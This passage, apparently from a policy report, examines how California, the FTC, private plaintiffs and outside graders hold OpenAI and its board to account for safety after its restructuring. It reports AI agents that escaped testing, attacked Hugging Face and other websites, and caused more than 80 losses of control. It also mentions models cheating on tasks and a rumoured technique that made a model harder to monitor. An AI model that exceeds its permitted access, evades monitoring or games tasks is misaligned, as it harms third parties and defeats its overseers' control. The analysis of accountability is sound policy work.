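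The memorandum sets no penalty for breaching it, though a judge could order OpenAI to do what it promised and punish the company for defying that order. The memorandum also gives the public no right to sue. In May 2026 a coalition could only write to Bonta, asking him to commission an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets and to check whether the Foundation was keeping its commitments, according to the Economic Security Project.

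The memorandum has only two parties, the attorney general and the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. Many of the promises concern OpenAI Group, but to enforce them the attorney general would first have to sue the Foundation, whose control over the company the memorandum is meant to protect. A lawyer from OpenAI's operating company signed for the Foundation.

Bonta had more leverage before he signed. The San Francisco Standard's *California puts OpenAI on notice about ‘serious concerns’ with ChatGPT’s safety* (2025) reports that he and Delaware's Kathy Jennings met OpenAI's senior lawyers that September to demand better protection for children, when the two could still complicate or perhaps halt the restructuring. Bonta expected a response in days or weeks. Bret Taylor, OpenAI's chair, said the company was fully committed to addressing their concerns, and OpenAI had announced parental controls two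 days before their letter. Once the restructuring closed, OpenAI no longer needed anything from Bonta's office and had less reason to respond quickly.

### California's investigation and lawsuit

Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in early September 2026. He said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a Politico report. On 30 September he served a subpoena extending the inquiry to other cybersecurity incidents and risks involving OpenAI's models, the California Attorney General's Office announced the next day. OpenAI replied that it would provide information about the incident and its response.

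The subpoena did not slow OpenAI's research for long, if at all. The company had paused training its most capable models on 25 September and resumed on 1 October, according to the complaint as reported in Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026).

Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group on 16 November, 47 days after serving the subpoena. It was the first state lawsuit over the cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. He alleges that OpenAI obstructed his investigation by answering with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the state also accuses the company of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety.

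Bonta could have asked a judge to enforce the subpoena. By suing instead, he can demand documents and question witnesses under oath about the whole case, and a judge can settle disputes over what OpenAI must hand over. But he has to prove his allegations, and OpenAI can demand evidence from the state.

In the allegation that drew the most attention, the California Attorney General's complaint says OpenAI admitted in its own answers that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The gap is awkward for OpenAI because on 16 September it had adopted a framework for disclosing these incidents and promised to err on the side of transparency "even when significance is uncertain".

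IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out that these are cases the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, and that some may have been minor. Bonta has the figure only because OpenAI supplied it, which complicates the charge of stonewalling. His stronger complaint is that OpenAI gave him a total without the details he needs to judge how serious the cases were.

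### Two legal grounds

California's Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state's main argument under it is that OpenAI's conduct did not match its assurances. OpenAI had told the public that it tested dangerous models in secure environments under robust monitoring. According to the complaint, it deliberately removed safeguards during experiments and did not run the continuous monitoring described in its Preparedness Framework.

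This argument could turn a voluntary promise into an enforceable one. Violating the framework carries no penalty of its own, but a company that publishes a safety policy and then ignores it may be deceiving the public. A state suing under this law has to show only that the statement was likely to mislead people, not that a customer relied on it. OpenAI has admitted that its monitors were not running on the tests that led to the attack. It could still argue that the framework did not promise monitoring of every internal test, so the case may depend heavily on the framework's exact wording. If California wins, other companies will probably make their safety promises vaguer.

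The second ground is public nuisance. California argues that the possible harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe testing. This claim does not depend on any misleading statement, so it could succeed even if OpenAI's assurances were accurate, but it is harder to prove. The known attacks hit particular organisations, including Australian government websites whose non-public data the agents allegedly reached in June. The complaint mentions power grids and hospitals as examples of what could be harmed. A judge would have to accept that creating such a risk already interferes with the public's rights.

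Bonta wants an order requiring OpenAI to introduce monitoring systems and secure testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). He also wants the company to return improperly obtained money, give up profits from the alleged violations, and pay $2,500 per violation for each defendant.

The penalties depend on how the court counts violations. If it treated each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each defendant, they would owe $400,000 in total. If it counted each of the roughly 17,600 actions agents took in the attack on Hugging Face, they would owe $88 million. OpenAI could pay either sum, and profits are hard to identify at a company that loses billions of dollars a quarter, so the order on testing matters most. Any penalty on the Foundation would also come from charitable money that Bonta's office is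 supposed to protect, though $88 million is a tiny part of the Foundation's stake, which Not For Private Gain values at close to $200 billion.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address its models' misbehaviour, including publishing technical and independent reports, strengthening safeguards and creating a framework to identify when agents depart from their instructions. He said the company would keep working with Bonta's office on industry-wide standards.

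His objection that the suit singles out OpenAI is partly fair, since Anthropic and Meta have had similar incidents. Bonta said in September that he was examining Anthropic too, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. But OpenAI's incident was the largest known, and the deception claim is about assurances OpenAI itself gave.

### Why Bonta did not sue over the memorandum

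The complaint includes no claim for breach of the memorandum. Its caption cites the Unfair Competition Law and the state's nuisance statute, and its opening paragraphs, which outline the case, don't mention the memorandum. Bonta could have added a breach claim without changing courts, because the case was already in San Francisco Superior Court, which the memorandum designates for disputes.

Consumer law suits him better because it provides penalties and lets him sue OpenAI Group, which is not a party to the memorandum, directly. He would also have had trouble proving a breach of the memorandum. It requires directors to consider only the mission on safety questions, so the state would have to show what the directors were thinking. As far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, no director took part in the decision to continue the tests. The Safety and Security Committee had the power over safety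 practices that the memorandum requires, and the memorandum does not require staff to tell the committee about an incident.

OpenAI could therefore have kept every safety promise in the memorandum and still had the Hugging Face incident. Not For Private Gain, however, rates OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" on the mission-only duty and on its promise to give the Foundation the staff and resources it needs. The promise would be easier to test in court than the duty, because a judge could look at how many people the Foundation requested and how many it received. But if the Foundation never asked for any, OpenAI has probably not broken the promise.

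Bonta can still sue over the memorandum later, and documents from the current case may show whether he has grounds. A settlement could also add a duty to report every loss of control to the committee and the attorney general within a few days, with a fixed penalty for each failure to do so.

California's SB 53 carries penalties and gives Bonta another means of enforcement, which he did not use in November. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI had broken that law by releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that the law requires little more than that companies "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly about it". Bonta's office told the magazine it was committed to enforcing state laws. SB 53 would have been a poor fit for the Hugging Face incident because OpenAI's framework under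 that law largely excludes internal models.

### The Federal Trade Commission's demands

The FTC sent demands for information to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October 2026, the day eight states sued OpenAI over ChatGPT. Companies must answer these demands, and the FTC can ask a federal court to compel a company that refuses. A demand is not an accusation, and the agency can close an inquiry without taking action. If the answers suggest deception or unfair treatment of consumers, the agency can sue or negotiate an order.

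The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of the general ban on unfair or deceptive practices. It can issue an order, and breaking that order carries penalties, like the $5 billion that Facebook paid. A first order against OpenAI or Anthropic might cost the company little at first, but it would make the next broken promise far more expensive. The order could also assign duties to directors, as the 2019 Facebook order did.

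Pennsylvania Attorney General Dave Sunday joined a coalition of 15 states demanding transparency from OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident, according to his office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. A joint letter has less force than a subpoena, but a company that answers it incompletely may then face several subpoenas.

### Why private enforcement has been weak

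Elon Musk made the best-funded private attempt to enforce OpenAI's mission when he sued the company in 2024. In *Musk v. Altman*, he accused OpenAI of abandoning its purpose of developing AI for humanity's benefit rather than for profit. OpenAI and Sam Altman denied this, and Altman said Musk was trying to slow down a competitor.

Musk wanted California's support in his federal suit against OpenAI and had named Attorney General Bonta in it. In early 2025 Bonta asked the judge to dismiss him from the case, according to MLex's *California AG Bonta asks to be dismissed from Musk-OpenAI US lawsuit* (2025). That April his office also declined to join Musk's effort. TechRider.ro's *Procurorul general din California refuză să se alăture procesului intentat de Musk* reports that the office did not see how the suit served the public interest and suspected that Musk wanted OpenAI's charitable assets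 for himself. Musk's consortium had bid $97 billion for control of OpenAI two months earlier. Musk's lawyer replied that the office had misunderstood the bid.

In May 2026 the jury found that Musk had brought his claims too late, and the verdict did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. On appeal, Musk would have to overturn the finding about timing before any court could reach that question. An attorney general might still have time to sue, because California's charity law gives the state ten years to sue over a charitable trust. But Attorney General Bonta has accepted OpenAI's new structure, which makes it awkward for him to argue that the change betrayed the charity.

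The trial still helped people trying to supervise OpenAI by producing Zico Kolter's testimony about the two delays his committee had requested, Mira Murati's account of a false assurance about a safety review, and a list of Altman's investments. None of this had come out through the private meetings held with the attorney general under the memorandum.

Other private plaintiffs usually sue over their own injuries. According to Reuters, people have filed more than 30 suits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting alone. A bereaved family can win damages and perhaps a change to ChatGPT, but it can't ask a judge to make the OpenAI Foundation supervise the company properly. Charity law leaves that mainly to the attorney general.

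Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, and other plaintiffs have sued four companies. An advocacy group usually has to show that a company's conduct harmed the group or its members, so its case can fail before a judge considers whether the company kept its commitments. Such a group has particular difficulty challenging a broken safety promise that has not yet hurt an identifiable person, although these promises matter most for preventing a disaster.

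### Comparing the enforcers

| Enforcer | Access to information | Speed | Main remedies | Exposure to politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, under the memorandum | Regular meetings; advance notice of listed changes | Quick for talks; no court case yet | A court order to keep a promise | High: an elected official in a state that profits from AI |
| California, under consumer law | Subpoenas, then evidence gathered through the lawsuit | Sued 118 days after OpenAI disclosed the incident | Orders on testing; penalties; return of profits | High, for the same reason |
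| FTC | Compulsory demands | Often years | A long-term order, with penalties for breaking it | High: the president appoints the commissioners |
| Private plaintiffs | Documents and testimony, if a judge lets the case proceed | About two years from Musk's filing to the verdict | Mainly damages | Low, but plaintiffs have interests of their own |

California depends on the companies it regulates. It attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and the money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026). Bonta still sued OpenAI, but the state's dependence could affect the terms of a settlement, particularly if OpenAI threatened to expand elsewhere. The memorandum limits that threat only slightly, since the Foundation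 can agree to move either headquarters after 21 days' notice.

The FTC has a different weakness, because a new president can change its priorities. The Trump administration has tried to restrict the states' power to regulate AI. It has also organised an agreement in which major AI companies promise to develop the technology responsibly, but NPR notes that the agreement is nonbinding. Public Citizen accuses OpenAI of reversing its position, saying that Altman told the Senate in 2023 that regulation was essential but that by early 2025 the company was seeking self-regulation and a federal override of state protections. If Congress passed a broad override, the states could lose some of the laws they now rely on, and enforcement would depend far more on who runs the FTC.

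Having several enforcers makes it less likely that a company can satisfy one of them and carry on as before. Bonta's office is still best placed to act on OpenAI's governance, because it can combine evidence from its lawsuit with an agreement that already covers the Foundation's control and the Safety and Security Committee's powers. Delaware's attorney general has a similar agreement and could ask the Foundation what its directors knew before the California case reaches trial.

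## Reporting to the public and grading a board from outside

California's attorney general can demand OpenAI's internal records, but investors, journalists and users have to judge its directors from what the company publishes and what comes out in court. Five kinds of document are useful for this, though companies write most of them for other purposes.

| Document | When it appears | What it can reveal about a board | Main weakness |
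|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit or mission report | Yearly, if the company has promised one | What the company counts as success | The company chooses the measures |
| Safety framework | When the company adopts or revises it | Who is supposed to decide on a release | It contains promises, not a record of decisions |
| System card (a developer's account of how it tested a model) | With a major release | What the directors could have known about the model | It covers the model, not the decision |
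| Prospectus | When the company sells shares to the public | Who elects directors and which committees exist | The company writes it for investors |
| Court record | When someone sues | What directors did, under oath | It covers only what the lawyers asked about |

Outsiders have learned the most about OpenAI's board from court records, but only because Elon Musk sued. A prospectus is more dependable, since investors can sue over false statements in it. Investors could learn from Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), for example, that the company's president, Daniela Amodei, also chairs its board.

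### The yearly mission report

Delaware requires a public benefit corporation to report only to its stockholders, and only every two years. The Fletcher School's *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders?* overstates this duty when it describes an annual report to the public. OpenAI Group does have to report to the public, but under its restructuring agreements. According to Not For Private Gain, paragraph 17 of the California memorandum and a matching Delaware term require a public report at least once a year that demonstrates progress towards the mission.

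OpenAI Group does not appear to have published the report by early December 2026. On a strict reading, it was due within a year of the restructuring, which closed on 28 October 2025, so it is more than five weeks late. On a looser reading, the company has some time after its first year ends to write the report, as companies do with their accounts. An attorney general could enforce this promise more easily than most of the others, because a judge would not have to work out what any director was thinking.

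Not For Private Gain has listed eight topics that the report should cover. Most concern the directors, including how the Safety and Security Committee has used its authority and how it heard about the failures before the Hugging Face incident. Another is the "stop-and-assist" commitment in OpenAI's Charter, the statement of principles that the restructuring agreements require the company to keep publishing. In it, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first, and to help that project. Altman has said he expects OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026, yet the company has said little about who would decide that a rival was ahead, or how.

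The campaigners think the report will probably feature OpenAI's charitable giving prominently, because the company has been most willing to discuss that work. The OpenAI Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026 and planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year. That is about 0.5% of its roughly $200 billion stake in the company, while US law requires a private foundation to pay out 5%. The spending deserves a chapter, but it is little help in judging whether the Foundation supervises the company.

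Anthropic has already published its equivalent and promises a new one every year. The *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) measures the company against five goals: solving the technical problems of AI safety, making safe practice universal, strengthening democracy, expanding prosperity and sharing AI's benefits. None is about how the board makes decisions. Daniela Amodei writes in the foreword that she wouldn't expect anyone to take the company's progress "on faith". Her examples include help for teams fighting Ebola and more than 33,000 serious software flaws that security staff used Claude to find. These are product achievements that a company with a passive board could also have.

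The report ends with a commentary of up to two pages from the Long-Term Benefit Trust. This would be a natural place for the trustees to describe one decision each year that they or the directors they elected had changed.

Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, gave a good standard for such reports in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*. She said the real test comes "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly". By that standard, a reader should look first for a decision that cost the company money. OpenAI's decision to give up the GPT-6.1 Astra launch in September 2026 would be an example if the company explained what part, if any, its directors played.

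### Scoring safety frameworks

Lawmakers increasingly rely on companies' own safety frameworks, so researchers have tried to measure how much the companies promise in them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores range from 0%, if the company does not mention the subject, to 100%, if it meets the highest possible standard. Firm commitments score higher than phrases such as "we may consider". The paper weights the criteria by importance and gives a quotation and reasoning for each of the 780 scores, so readers can check them.

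The median overall score was only 18%. A company that matched the best of the 12 companies on each criterion would score 54%. The gap between the median and this combined score was widest in risk governance, which includes board oversight. Companies could close much of that gap by adopting rules their competitors have already written.

| Company | Overall | Risk governance | Board-level risk committee |
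|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 25% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 90% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 10% or less |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 10% or less |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 90% |

The other seven companies also scored 10% or less for a board-level risk committee. Naver, a South Korean internet company with one of the lowest overall scores, tied with OpenAI because its framework leaves final decisions to the board or a risk management committee. This rule is clear but doesn't show how often Naver's directors have made those decisions, or how well.

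OpenAI scored 90% because its Preparedness Framework lets the Safety and Security Committee review decisions and demand reports, and says the board "may reverse a decision and/or mandate a revised course of action". OpenAI wrote that passage in April 2025, when a single board governed the whole organisation. Since the restructuring, the committee's power over the company has depended on an unpublished contract, so the score describes an arrangement that has changed. The score also doesn't reflect how many decisions, if any, the committee has reversed.

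Anthropic's 25% is out of date too. It is based on the May 2025 version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026. That version scored low here because it had no designated risk committee, although it scored 75% on a separate criterion for having the Long-Term Benefit Trust. According to a Reuters report in The Standard, Anthropic's board now has a safety and risk committee made up of Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official. Press accounts do not describe the committee's powers.

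Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company may do more or less than it publishes. They cite xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card, a document much like a system card, despite a commitment to share evaluation results. They also acknowledge that they grade whether a company describes a process, not how good the process is. A board could therefore raise its company's score considerably by adding one well-drafted paragraph. They disclose that their organisation, SaferAI, helped the Emirati company G42 write the framework that came third overall.

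An outside audit would show whether a company follows its framework, provided it covers more than paperwork. Anthropic's 2025 policy promised a review about once a year, but only of "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The reviewer could confirm that a report had reached the board but could not judge whether the directors had responded sensibly. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors.

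### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, grades companies more broadly. For the summer 2026 edition of its *AI Safety Index*, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including safety frameworks, current harms, and governance and accountability. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* gives their scores as 2.66, 2.28 and 2.01, on a scale where an A is worth 4. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

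The reviewers' advice to each company is more useful for judging its board than the company's grade. The reviewers found it unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a release independently of the executives. They want OpenAI to stop its leaders from overriding the internal Safety Advisory Group. A director at either company could raise these points at the next board meeting.

The index uses more sources than the framework scores do, including a survey of the companies, but it is harder for readers to check. Each expert chooses how to weight the evidence, and the institute publishes only the averages. A grade of C could mean that all seven reviewers thought a company mediocre or that they disagreed sharply. The two projects also rank companies differently. Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind because Meta's written commitments are more explicit, while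 the index puts Google DeepMind ahead.

The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, about seven weeks before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI led the risk assessment category in that edition because it ran a broad range of tests and worked with outside testers. Both may have been real strengths, but the category evidently did not measure whether OpenAI could contain the agents it was testing.

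The Future of Life Institute publishes grades in the hope of creating "reputational pressure to meet higher standards". The evidence that this works is mixed. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and several companies published fuller frameworks, though legal deadlines in the United States and Europe were also approaching. But the index also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally as their models approached danger thresholds. Some cited what competitors might do, which suggests that competition influenced them more than poor grades did.

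Other outsiders grade the models themselves. The startup Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker in December 2026 and found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated on tasks least often, in 0.8% of runs, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Such figures let directors check what managers tell them. But Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder and chief scientist, also chairs the committee that can stop OpenAI's releases. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings, and nothing suggests that Kolter favoured OpenAI. The Foundation should still disclose whether OpenAI buys anything from his company.

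### Who can say no?

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a four-part test for who can stop a system, which depends less on the grader's judgement. A company must name the person who owns the decision, not a committee or job title. It must also give the date the arrangement took or will take effect, a number that others can measure, and a stop that someone has used or tested. A test of the stop counts only if an independent observer watched it, but a company may instead admit that nobody has used or tested one.

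Kolter's testimony in *Musk v. Altman* about two formal requests to delay a model is the best material for trying the test on OpenAI.

| Part of the test | What the public record shows | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Decision owner | Kolter chairs the committee that made the requests | Who at the company accepted each delay and later approved the release |
| Date | Both requests came before he testified on 12 May 2026 | When the committee made each request, and when its contract with the company took effect |
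| Number | Two formal requests, and many less formal delays | How many models the committee reviewed, and how long each delay lasted |
| Stop | The committee met no pushback, by Kolter's account | Whether it has ever ordered a halt, or rehearsed one with an outsider watching |

OpenAI gets partial credit on every line. The committee gained its independence in September 2024, and Kolter did not say whether the two requests came before or after the restructuring in October 2025. If both came before, they are not evidence of how the committee's power works now that the Foundation and the company are separate corporations. The number of requests is also hard to interpret without the total number of reviews. Two delays in five reviews would suggest a demanding committee, while two in fifty might suggest a relaxed one.

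The requirement for a single decision owner is hard to apply to a board, because directors decide by majority vote. OpenAI could still meet the requirement's purpose by publishing how each committee member voted and naming the executive who signed the release. Rosenbacke and colleagues also warn against treating the number of stops as a score. They want reviewers to judge how a company made a decision rather than how it turned out, since a surgeon judged by death rates can lower them by turning away the sickest patients. Their argument draws on fifty older safeguards, such as automatic trading halts on stock exchanges, and nobody has yet shown that publishing these answers makes an AI company safer.

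Kolter has cited confidentiality when declining to discuss the committee's work. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a reasonable solution, in which a supervisor would read the full record of a decision and the public would see only who owned the decision, whether anyone challenged it and what happened. OpenAI could publish that much about both delays without revealing anything about the models' abilities. It could also rehearse a halt while one of its new outside assessors watched. Nvidia already promises regular safety drills in its framework.

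### Two campaign assessments

The September 2026 update from Not For Private Gain is the most thorough public check on OpenAI's restructuring agreements. Its five signatories, from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI, rated each of 20 commitments.

| Rating | Number of commitments |
|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 |
| Presumed compliant | 8 |
| Partially compliant | 1 |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 |
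| Uncertain or to be determined | 3 |

The campaigners found no outright breaches by OpenAI, but they could confirm full compliance on only a quarter of the commitments, such as keeping both headquarters in California. The most common rating, "presumed compliant", means that nobody outside the company has seen evidence either way, so the ratings are better evidence of OpenAI's secrecy than of its conduct. They also go out of date quickly. When the campaigners rated OpenAI, they were still waiting for a second director who served only the Foundation, and the company then appointed Paul Christiano on 9 September.

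The campaigners' doubts rest partly on inference. They rate the duty to consider only the mission on safety questions as potentially breached because of the Hugging Face incident and others. These incidents are well documented, but they show that OpenAI's controls failed, not that a director put money ahead of the mission. The doubt about the Foundation's resources is stronger, because the campaigners found announcements of staff for grantmaking but none for supervising the company. Such staff could still exist without having been announced. The campaigners also repeat a rumour, clearly labelled as one, that OpenAI had accepted a technique that made Astra harder to monitor.

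Encode's founder, Sneha Revanur, was also one of the seven reviewers for the AI Safety Index, so the two assessments are not wholly separate opinions when they agree. This overlap is not a reason to dismiss either one.

The *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign site published for the first anniversary of the restructuring, is shorter and more hostile. Its facts about the overlapping boards and the directors' outside interests are mostly sound and come with links. It also infers motives, saying the timing of Christiano's appointment looks like a "PR move", although the company met its deadline and he has openly criticized the industry on safety.

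Its section on safety is less reliable. The site says OpenAI removed safety from its mission, but its source, Fortune (2026), reported a change of wording in a tax return. Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI compliant on keeping the mission unchanged. The site's summary also says OpenAI has dissolved four safety teams since the mission changed, but its longer text says this happened over roughly two years, a period that began well before the restructuring. The site places the end of the Preparedness team "right before" the Hugging Face incident. The Financial Times dated that change to the end of July, after the attack, and OpenAI denies disbanding the team.

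The site does include one point in OpenAI's favour. After the incident, the company asked California's governor to strengthen SB 53 with shutdown controls and independent audits. The campaigners reply that OpenAI's own reforms are still voluntary. The *OpenAI Report Card* is most useful as an index to court filings and official letters that readers can open themselves.
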